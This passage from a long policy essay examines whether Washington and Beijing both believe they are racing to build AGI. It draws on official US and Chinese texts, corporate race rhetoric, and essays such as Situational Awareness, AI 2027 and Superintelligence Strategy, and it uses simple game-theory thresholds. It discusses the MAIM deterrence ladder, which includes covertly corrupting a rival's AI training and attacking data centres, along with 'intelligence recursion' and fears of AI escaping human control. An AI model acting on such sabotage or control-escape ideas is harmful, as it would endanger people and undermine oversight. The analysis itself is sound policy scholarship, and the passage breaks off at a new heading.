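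The commission put its tenth main recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, in a classified annex. Members of Congress with access can read it, but everyone else knows only its general subject and can't tell whether it concerns AGI. Secrecy may keep some alarming language from Beijing, but Chinese officials who remember the 2024 report's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI could easily guess that the proposal had moved to the annex. If they guessed wrong, the commission could not correct them without revealing something about the annex's contents.

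In March 2026, before its annual report in November, the commission published *Two Loops*, a paper by one of its analysts (Luong, 2026). Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and described the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI. But she wrote that China was following "a fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won", in which success depends much less on a single breakthrough than on using AI widely across the economy and improving it along the way. She left open whether Beijing preferred this approach or had adopted it because it lacked chips.

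This is hard to reconcile with what Helberg told Reuters. If Luong is right, the two countries are competing hard but not racing for the same thing. But her paper is one analyst's work, and the commissioners have not withdrawn their recommendation.

### What the president has said

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer quotes its opening line, that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan has much more authority than the 2024 recommendation because it comes from the White House. Congress can ignore a commission, and a president can tell a foreign leader that a commission does not speak for him, but he cannot easily say that about his own plan.

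The plan's opening line is a slogan. The rest sets out policies to remove regulations that slow companies down, discourage states from passing their own AI laws, speed up data centre construction, and have the government buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon. A government could do all of this without trying to build AGI.

Some of the president's advisers did not believe AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, who led AI policy there at the time, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology rather than China's. In that kind of race, each side tries to sell more chips and software than the other. Coming second would be expensive, but the losing country would not face a rival with superintelligence.

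Some senior officials under President Biden were instead concerned with a race to build AGI. They worried that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and they tried to deny China the chips it would need. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. Both administrations believed there was a race, but they disagreed about what counted as winning and what to do about chips, so a Chinese reader who knew only that Washington believed in a race could not have predicted either policy.

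In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. In it, he compared the programme's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, but in its advice on AGI rather than on using AI in science. Anyone who noticed only the comparison might conclude that Trump had accepted the commission's proposal.

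In September 2026, Trump also spoke publicly against slowing AI down. This is the plainest of the American statements on the pace of AI, and nobody in the government has more authority. It is still weaker than a commitment, because he can change his mind and his successor can reverse his position, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

### How companies use the race argument

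Companies had been describing AI as a race with China long before 2024. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The claim that China had such a project was circulating in Washington seven years before the commission proposed an American one, though the commissioners may never have heard the story and could have arrived at the obvious comparison to the atomic bomb on their own.

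The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems and had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. He had already told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

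Companies have also used this argument against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 California considered a law that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the law would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

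Two companies with opposite interests each tell Congress that their policy is the way to beat China. Anthropic has argued that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

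A company can profit from a claim that is true, and the article's author accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. The article also has a point of view, and one of her co-authors on a related paper calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, now called Coefficient Giving. The author discloses this and names the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy, which makes her account more credible. The article is good evidence that companies use the argument whenever it suits them, but it cannot show how much of American policy would have been different without them.

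### The case for talking about a race

Officials who talk about a race usually want Congress to spend money or change the law, and Congress may well ignore a more careful account of Chinese policy. In its 2024 report, the commission complained that American policy had for years responded inadequately to China's technological ambitions. Between 2021 and 2024, as warnings about China multiplied, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. The warnings plausibly contributed to the increase, though they were probably not the only cause, since AI was improving quickly.

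The case is strongest if China is a committed racer, because a country that holds back alone does worse than if it had raced too. Officials who think this is likely have a duty to warn people, and they cannot wait for proof that might come too late. Preparation does not rule out restraint, since a country that is well ahead can wait with less risk, as in the hydrogen bomb debate.

This supports spending money on research, protecting secrets and watching China closely. It supports less strongly the claim that China is racing to AGI, which the commission had not backed up. It is also not clear that American AI needed a wartime effort to stay ahead. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. A higher estimate for China was $98 billion, less than a third of the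 American figure.

### How the message sounds abroad

These texts were mostly written for Americans, but foreigners can read them too, often in a simplified form. Two news reports, for example, presented advice to Congress as something Congress was doing. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributes the proposal to Congress, though the article explains that a commission made it. A week later, Valverde (2024), in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, told readers of a Mexican business site that Congress "is considering" the programme.

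Press reports can change the commission's meaning in other ways. The commission had written that China would pursue its "geopolitical ambitions" even as its economy faltered. The English text of a report by The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, instead described ambitions "to dominate advanced industries" and said the economy might falter by 2025. A government that relies on summaries may see many such small changes, and it cannot easily tell which version its rival thinks it has read.

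The American texts meet the last three of the five conditions for common knowledge (plainness, authority and repetition) to very different degrees.

| Text | Plainness | Authority | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, 2021 | Clear that China is a rival | Advisers only | Others have often repeated the warning |
| Manhattan Project recommendation, 2024 | Clear about racing, unclear about the goal | Advisers only, though unanimous | Absent from the main published recommendations of 2025 |
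| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Clear about dominance, unclear about what counts as winning | The White House | The president's later texts keep the theme |
| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | Clear about using AI to speed up science | The president, in a formal order | Repeats the comparison with the Manhattan Project, for a different purpose |
| Trump's remarks, September 2026 | Clear about not slowing down | The president, who could reverse himself | Consistent with his earlier policy |

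The claim that the United States is in a race with China has the most authority and is repeated most often, but it is also the vaguest. The claim that the United States is racing to AGI matters most for the games described earlier, and it appears outright only in the 2024 recommendation. A careful reader in Beijing could be nearly certain that Washington talks about a race, but much less certain what it is racing to build.

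How much American talk of an AI race should worry Beijing depends on why Beijing thinks Americans talk this way. Suppose Beijing believes there is a 75 percent chance that Washington is willing to hold back, and will consider holding back itself only if that chance is at least two thirds. A government committed to racing would certainly talk about a race. If Beijing thinks a government willing to hold back would also do so 80 percent of the time, because it helps to get money from Congress, then hearing such talk lowers Beijing's estimate only to 71 percent, which is still above its threshold. If Beijing thinks a willing government would talk this way 30 percent of the time, its estimate falls to 47 percent, and Beijing races.

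People in Washington know how useful it is there to mention China, so they discount claims that do, and they may assume that officials in Beijing discount them too. The intelligence official who heard Altman's claim in 2017 could investigate it and conclude that it was a sales pitch. A Chinese official who reads Wang's advertisement can suspect that it is also a sales pitch, but he cannot tell whether the president suspects it too.

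## What have widely read essays added?

American officials have said more about being in a race than about what they are racing to build. Four widely read texts by authors outside government, published between June 2024 and April 2025, are more specific. Three discuss AGI or superintelligence by name and predict what the Chinese government will come to believe about it. In the fourth, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of "powerful AI" and proposed a strategy whose success depends on how rival governments respond. None of the authors could speak for the US government, but a Chinese official could learn a good deal from the texts about what Americans expect of China.

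### Beijing wakes up

Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. In the introduction, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. He did not think China's leaders were among them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part about China, he judged that American companies had bet far more on AI than anyone in China, and that Chinese models at best matched second-tier American ones.

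He expected this to change when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". As AI began to do programmers' work and companies built trillion-dollar data centres, both governments would notice. China could then catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. In the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

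Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know the party's intentions. He advised Americans to assume a full-scale Chinese effort anyway, to tighten security at the AI companies, and to aim for a lead of two years instead of two months. A country that far ahead could stop for six months to make a dangerous system safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. The offer would work only if Chinese leaders realised that they could not win and accepted it. Aschenbrenner thought they might instead make a last attempt to sabotage the American project.

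Aschenbrenner called an earlier treaty "fanciful", because a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also want to have it first. In the RAND model, taking AGI seriously would raise both the shared danger, c, and the gain from racing, g. The belief threshold is g divided by c, so it stays the same if both triple and falls if c grows by a larger factor than g. Aschenbrenner's best reason for expecting g to grow more is in a footnote. American and Soviet leaders could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. If a few months' lead on AGI were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. This is a good argument that g would be large, but it does not show how large c would be.

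*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar expectation into a month-by-month story. In it, China's leader distrusts software companies and has tried to avoid a big push on AI. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he starts to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal an American model. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

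By August 2027 the Chinese government in the story wants an arms control treaty because it is losing, but its overtures "lead nowhere". The White House thinks it must keep going or lose catastrophically. Such an offer would be hard to believe in reality too, because a government that was committed to racing but falling behind would also want its rival to stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommended no policy in the scenario, but said they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. They wrote a more hopeful ending as well as one in which the race continues.

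### The price of coming second

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about the good that AI could do, which he thought most people underestimated. But he also proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI.

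This strategy avoids war only if Beijing concludes that the offer is better than competing. Yet a Chinese leader who believes Transformer's version of the terms will think that coming second means the end of party rule. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, the second country receives 2 and the belief threshold is 67 percent. If Beijing thinks coming second is worth −1 instead, its gain from racing rises from 2 to 2.75, and its belief threshold rises to 92 percent.

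Aschenbrenner sent a mixed message on the same point. His essay promised China non-interference, but in an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he listed "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the entente strategy was against American security interests but was gaining support among people in national security, AI safety and technology in the United States and allied countries. He wrote that some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China", so anyone in Beijing who read his criticism also learned those private names. Amodei later wrote, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that he had tried in the 2024 essay to lay out the dream of a civilization that had dealt with the risks of AI, though a rival may remember a different part of that essay.

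### How a forecast becomes a second-order belief

An American who believes the forecast that Beijing will wake up to AGI expects less restraint from China, which is a first-order belief. A Chinese official may be sure that the forecast is wrong, but he still learns that some Americans believe it, and he has to guess whether any of them are in the White House.

Suppose a willing Washington will race if it believes Aschenbrenner's forecast and hold back if it does not. As before, Washington has a 90 percent chance of being willing, and the belief threshold is two thirds. A willing Beijing will then hold back only if it is at least 74 percent sure that a willing Washington rejects the forecast. A 26 percent chance that a willing Washington believes the forecast is therefore enough to make Beijing race, which would make the forecast come true. If the shared cost is 8 instead of 3, Beijing can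 hold back unless that chance is above 72 percent.

Similarly, even if everyone in Washington rejects the forecast, they have to consider whether Beijing thinks they accept it. A race could start this way without anyone in either government believing what Aschenbrenner wrote.

Beijing would also find the forecast hard to refute. Aschenbrenner described what China would do once it recognized the importance of AGI, so Chinese inaction today is consistent with the forecast. A Chinese denial would be weak evidence against it, because Beijing could issue one whatever its plans were.

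The effect of an essay therefore depends on who has read it and on who knows they have read it. None of this shows that either government has reasoned this way.

### Private readers and visible ones

*AI 2027* has the best-documented audience. More than a million people reportedly read it in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. After that interview, a Chinese official could know this rather than guess it, and Vance could expect the official to know. But reading a scenario doesn't imply believing it, and a government can easily disown a story by private citizens.

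The scenario also reached China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* covers nine Chinese-language responses, including mainstream news articles, forum discussions, personal blogs and videos on Bilibili, a site similar to YouTube. It also suggests using censorship patterns as a clue to what the government thinks about AGI. These patterns could be hard to interpret, since censors might leave an article alone either because officials do not mind it or because nobody important has noticed it.

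A million people who each open a web page alone are in much the same position as the Egyptians who noticed that their own loaves had shrunk. Each may not know whether the others have seen the same thing. People in a much smaller audience can know more about each other. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, his host announced that about 150 people were in the hall and 350 were online. The people in the hall could see each other, and each could go home knowing that others interested in foreign policy had heard the same talk. The leaders of both countries have never gathered in one room to hear Aschenbrenner's forecast.

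American writers on AI can at least see that they read each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues called Amodei's essay "commendable", borrowed his description of future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and linked to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security. Their fictional Pentagon contract has a DX rating, the procurement priority that the congressional commission had wanted for AI. In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner in the national security publication Lawfare. He thought the claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei's "famous 2024 essay".

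It is harder to show that officials acted on any of these texts. The commission recommended its programme to race to AGI five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, but the timing alone does not show that the commissioners got the idea from him.

### A threat that has to be public

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also predicted what a rival would believe, but used the prediction to argue against a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission that reported in 2021. Alexandr Wang had told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that January that America must win the AI war, so readers in Beijing who had seen both texts might reasonably have wondered which to believe.

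They argued that a government would fear for its survival if a rival came close to superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Either way, the government would try to stop the project. They noted that the United States had seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

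For this reason they rejected the commission's proposed Manhattan Project. Such a facility would be easy to spot by satellite, an attack could destroy it, and China "would not sit idle". They described the proposal as a project to build superintelligence, although the commission had asked for AGI and defined it ambiguously. If three well-informed Americans read the proposal in its more alarming sense, Chinese officials could easily do the same. They also rejected a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that would be grounds for a pause.

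Their alternative is deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each side would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt. A government could begin by spying on its rival, then secretly corrupt the training of an AI system, launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors.

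A forecast that both sides will race can become more dangerous as more people hear it, but a threat of sabotage deters only those who have heard it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". A government that suffers a limited cyberattack should be able to recognise it as a response to its AI project rather than the start of a war.

The RAND example with a shared cost of 1 shows what such a threat could achieve. A country gets 6 if both sides hold back and 7 if it races alone, so no amount of trust prevents a race. The table adds a chance that the rival will sabotage a country that races alone. The middle column assumes that sabotage leaves that country with 4, because it loses its project and suffers from the crisis that follows. The last column assumes that sabotage only cancels the gain from racing alone and leaves the country with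 6.

| Chance of sabotage | Expected payoff from racing alone, if sabotage leaves 4 | Expected payoff from racing alone, if sabotage leaves 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 6.1 |

In the middle column, mutual restraint is stable if each side thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other would sabotage it for racing. Suppose both governments are prepared to sabotage a racer, but each thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other would do so. Both will race and be sabotaged. If public warnings raise both estimates to 50 percent, neither gains by racing alone.

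Threats also have the advantage that, unlike promises, they can be credible without trust. A committed racer has every reason both to break a promise of restraint and to sabotage its rival, so Beijing could believe an American threat of sabotage even if it did not trust Washington at all.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues cannot issue the threat in an essay. Lawfare interviewed Hendrycks about the proposal, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund strongly endorsed it, but the fund is linked to Hendrycks's own organisation, so its endorsement is not independent. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, but they also wrote of a time when it will have become common knowledge, which only the governments can bring about.

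### Would the threat steady the rivalry?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to several critics. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues had argued that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Their argument roughly matches the last column of the table, where racing is better than restraint unless sabotage is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would face further escalation. If they are right, the middle column is closer to the truth, though nobody knows how much closer.

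The main objection to relying on publicity is that Beijing could know that Washington is ready to attack without knowing what would provoke it. Critics pointed out that the proposal lacked clear red lines and that governments can't see each other's progress clearly. If any large new data centre might provoke an attack, its owner has reason to hide it, fortify it or strike first. Publicity would then spread fear as well as caution, and each government, like Schelling's householder and burglar, would have reason to attack first for fear that the other will.

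Hendrycks and Khoja answered that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since intelligence agencies would spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. But an announced threat gives the other side another reason to hide. In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that even rumours of fortified data centres could alarm a rival. They suggested inspections and formal understandings against fortification, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They had presented deterrence as a way to avoid lengthy treaty negotiations, but stable deterrence seems to require some negotiation.

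On red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where the line is. This example is weaker support than it seems, because an attacker knows when it is about to black out a country, while a company that gradually hands more of its research to AI may not know when it has reached an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja also proposed ongoing talks to clarify the lines over time.

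Another objection concerns what leaders will believe. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* identifies the argument's first claim as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival. Delaney, Peter Wildeford and David Abecassis questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act in this way. If Beijing does not expect superintelligence, it has no reason to threaten anyone's project. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the issue as their own. Like Aschenbrenner, they gave little evidence for their assumption about Chinese beliefs, which may not hold for China's leaders even if it holds for the analysts who advise them.

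### Describing a race

These writers can reply that they were describing a race and did not create it. Aschenbrenner expected visible progress in AI to make both governments take it seriously. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending, and would welcome scenarios from people who disagreed. Hendrycks and Khoja thought some critics were blaming their proposal for dangers that superintelligence would bring anyway.

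This is a good defence of their motives but a less complete defence of the texts, because a forecast about what a government will believe can reach that government. The defence is strongest if the forecasts are right. If trillion-dollar data centres would have alerted Beijing anyway, an essay can at most have alerted it a little sooner. Publicly predicting that Beijing would race could do more harm if it would otherwise have stayed out.

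Some readers may also doubt Aschenbrenner's motives. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore stands to profit from the construction he called for. He may still be sincere, since someone who believed his forecast would also invest in it. But Beijing might treat his essay as a sales pitch and worry less about it.

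Hendrycks and Amodei have both changed what they say in public. In March 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to define the thresholds for escalation, but by September he and Khoja were defending some ambiguity. Amodei has moved further, though only recently. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier work. In another publication that year, Anthropic still described the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as among the greatest threats to a good outcome. In September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. A Chinese official who has followed these statements has to judge whether Amodei has changed his mind about China or only about how fast AI should progress.

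## Do Washington and Beijing share the belief that they are racing?

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry replied two days later. Amodei had called for AI companies to coordinate their pace, but he had also written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports. According to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*, Beijing accused him of "fearmongering" and "malicious competition" over his remarks about China. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, the spokesman instead attacked American calls to slow AI down as part of a Cold War playbook to hobble a rival. The difference matters because Beijing might still agree to slow down if it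 objects to being treated as an enemy, but not if it sees every appeal for restraint as a trick.

On either account, the exchange partly meets the first two conditions for a public text. An American essay reached the Chinese government, and the reply showed Americans that it had. But a spokesman's reply does not show whether China's president, Xi Jinping, knew of the essay, or what he thinks the two countries are competing for.

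The official American texts mostly describe a contest to lead the world in AI, and only one explicitly calls for a race to AGI. The two governments could both believe they are competing for AI leadership without both believing they are racing to AGI.

### American talk in Beijing

After the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, President Trump said that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Days later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang said China wanted to keep AI from becoming "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), dated 26 July, describes AI as an "international public good". Both Chinese statements came out at an annual conference, so officials may have drafted them before seeing the American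 plan, even though they look like replies to it.

Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai for the same conference and gave Transformer better evidence. She said a Chinese participant at one meeting had complained that the American plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This second-hand account of one unnamed person's remark does not show what China's leaders thought, but it does suggest that people involved in Chinese AI policy had read the line within days and expected it to count against them at home.

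Chinese scholars have also written about American policy. Soon after the conference, China Daily quoted Zeng Jinghan, a professor in Hong Kong, who called the American pursuit of supremacy confrontational and "zero-sum". Xue Lan (2026), who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Guangming Daily newspaper article *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* that certain leading countries treat "winning the AI competition" as the key to technological hegemony. He did not name the United States, but he listed deregulation, investment, export controls and a strategy of exporting "full-stack" AI, so he had evidently followed American policy in some detail.

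In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？*, Li Yan (2026) blamed Americans' thinking on domestic politics and a poor understanding of the technology. Li, who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, regarded competition between the two countries as normal and asked both to compete with restraint.

Xi has addressed the subject himself, though less directly. In his keynote at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint describes as a veiled jab at the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

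All of this is good evidence that Chinese officials and experts have heard that Washington wants to dominate AI, but much weaker evidence that they have heard Americans talk of a race to AGI. Xi, Xue and Li all objected to American dominance, and none of them mentioned the congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project.

The two governments have also begun direct talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and that the first session took place in September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said a second round would follow in November and that the two sides had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks meet the second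 condition better than any speech because people in a meeting can see each other listening, as in Chwe's circles. But the talks are private, and outsiders do not know whether anyone mentioned AGI.

### AGI in Chinese plans

Transformer traces Washington's fears of losing an AI race to a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal implies a contest, but not necessarily one to build AGI.

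The AI+ initiative, now China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that party leaders have long asked what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

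The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions something like AGI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners encourage work on AI agents, robotics and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

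The phrase is hard to interpret. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", so it may refer to a system with many uses rather than one that matches human intelligence. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society listed AGI among the technologies the planners wanted to promote. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, found the signals on AGI "tellingly sparse". She noted that the government's annual work report, issued the same month, left the term out, and concluded that officials saw it as a goal for later years.

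The planners were much plainer about rivalry, writing that competition between major countries was "more intricate and intense than ever" and that China should "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He found striking similarities to the American Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed it up. However, the planners' chapter on AI+ is about seizing "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and a country can compete fiercely for those without trying to be the first to build AGI.

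### Evidence for a Chinese race

Computing power should be a better guide than wording, because the most advanced AI systems need so much of it. Transformer reported that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, which any serious state effort to build AGI would require. The Five-Year Plan complicates this a little, because it includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" and a nationwide system for scheduling computing work. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the scheduling system is a way to reduce waste by sending work to data centres with spare capacity. That does not explain the clusters, which could be useful for training AGI, though studying their feasibility is still a long way from a national AGI project.

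Chinese companies are more open about their aims. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's announcement as a reason not to pause, arguing that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Yet even if Alibaba spent all the money in one year, it would be investing less than a sixth of what four American companies invested in 2025.

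Chinese researchers also don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI and thinks that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, also thinks AGI needs a body. An American who learns that a prominent Chinese scientist wants to build AGI could easily assume that the plan is to build a larger data centre when the scientist is thinking of a robot.

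Two more recent reports fit the idea of a race better. According to Mint, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. This is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues considered the clearest trigger for sabotage. Tang also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", so he was treating the danger as real.

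The other report is that Beijing reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had done so. This is the best evidence of the Chinese state racing to catch up with a particular American model. But a government might want such a system to find weaknesses in its own networks before others do, so the episode does not show that Beijing is racing to AGI. Beijing's reaction resembles the caution Jervis described, which a rival can easily mistake for ambition.

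Chinese aims may also change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. If that is why China is concentrating on applications, it might behave differently once it has more chips.

### What can the texts reveal about China's leaders?

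Xi and his colleagues have probably heard the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI expert, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's most senior members. According to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, Zheng warned in July that AI able to improve itself might escape human control. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but only official summaries of its sessions are public. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu quotes Xi as telling the April session that China must "face the gaps squarely, redouble our efforts", which sounds more like a call to catch up than a warning about the technology's dangers.

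Official documents do mention some of the danger. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" and compete with humanity for control. The regulator was describing something close to superintelligence, but as a threat to prevent rather than a goal to pursue. In the RAND model, the warning is evidence about c, the shared danger, not about the gain from racing.

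In a July 2026 speech, Xi said that governments should keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. She was not convinced that Chinese leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or the use of domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a real but modest change. She said that officials regarded the gravest risks as distant when Chinese models lagged well behind, and that they pay more attention now because the models are approaching the frontier. She left open whether the change was sincere.

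These texts are harder to interpret because each addresses a particular audience. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in an internet policy magazine. As quoted in Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen called AI the "main battlefield" of global technological competition and a new track for strategic contests between major powers. Less than three weeks later, Xie told American readers of Newsweek that the two countries needed "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race".

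Washington cannot tell from these statements whether it faces a willing but frightened government or a committed racer. Either could warn its own officials about American AI and also ask Washington to slow down, since even a committed racer would like its rival to slow down.

Translation adds another difficulty. Chen referred to "major powers" in the sentence about strategic contests, but Mint described him as seeing AI as the main battleground of China's "rivalry with the U.S." This interpretation is reasonable, because Chen named two American AI models as threats elsewhere in the article. Still, an American official who read only the English version would think Chen had been blunter than he was, and Chen would not know which version the official had read.

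### How each side hears the other's warnings

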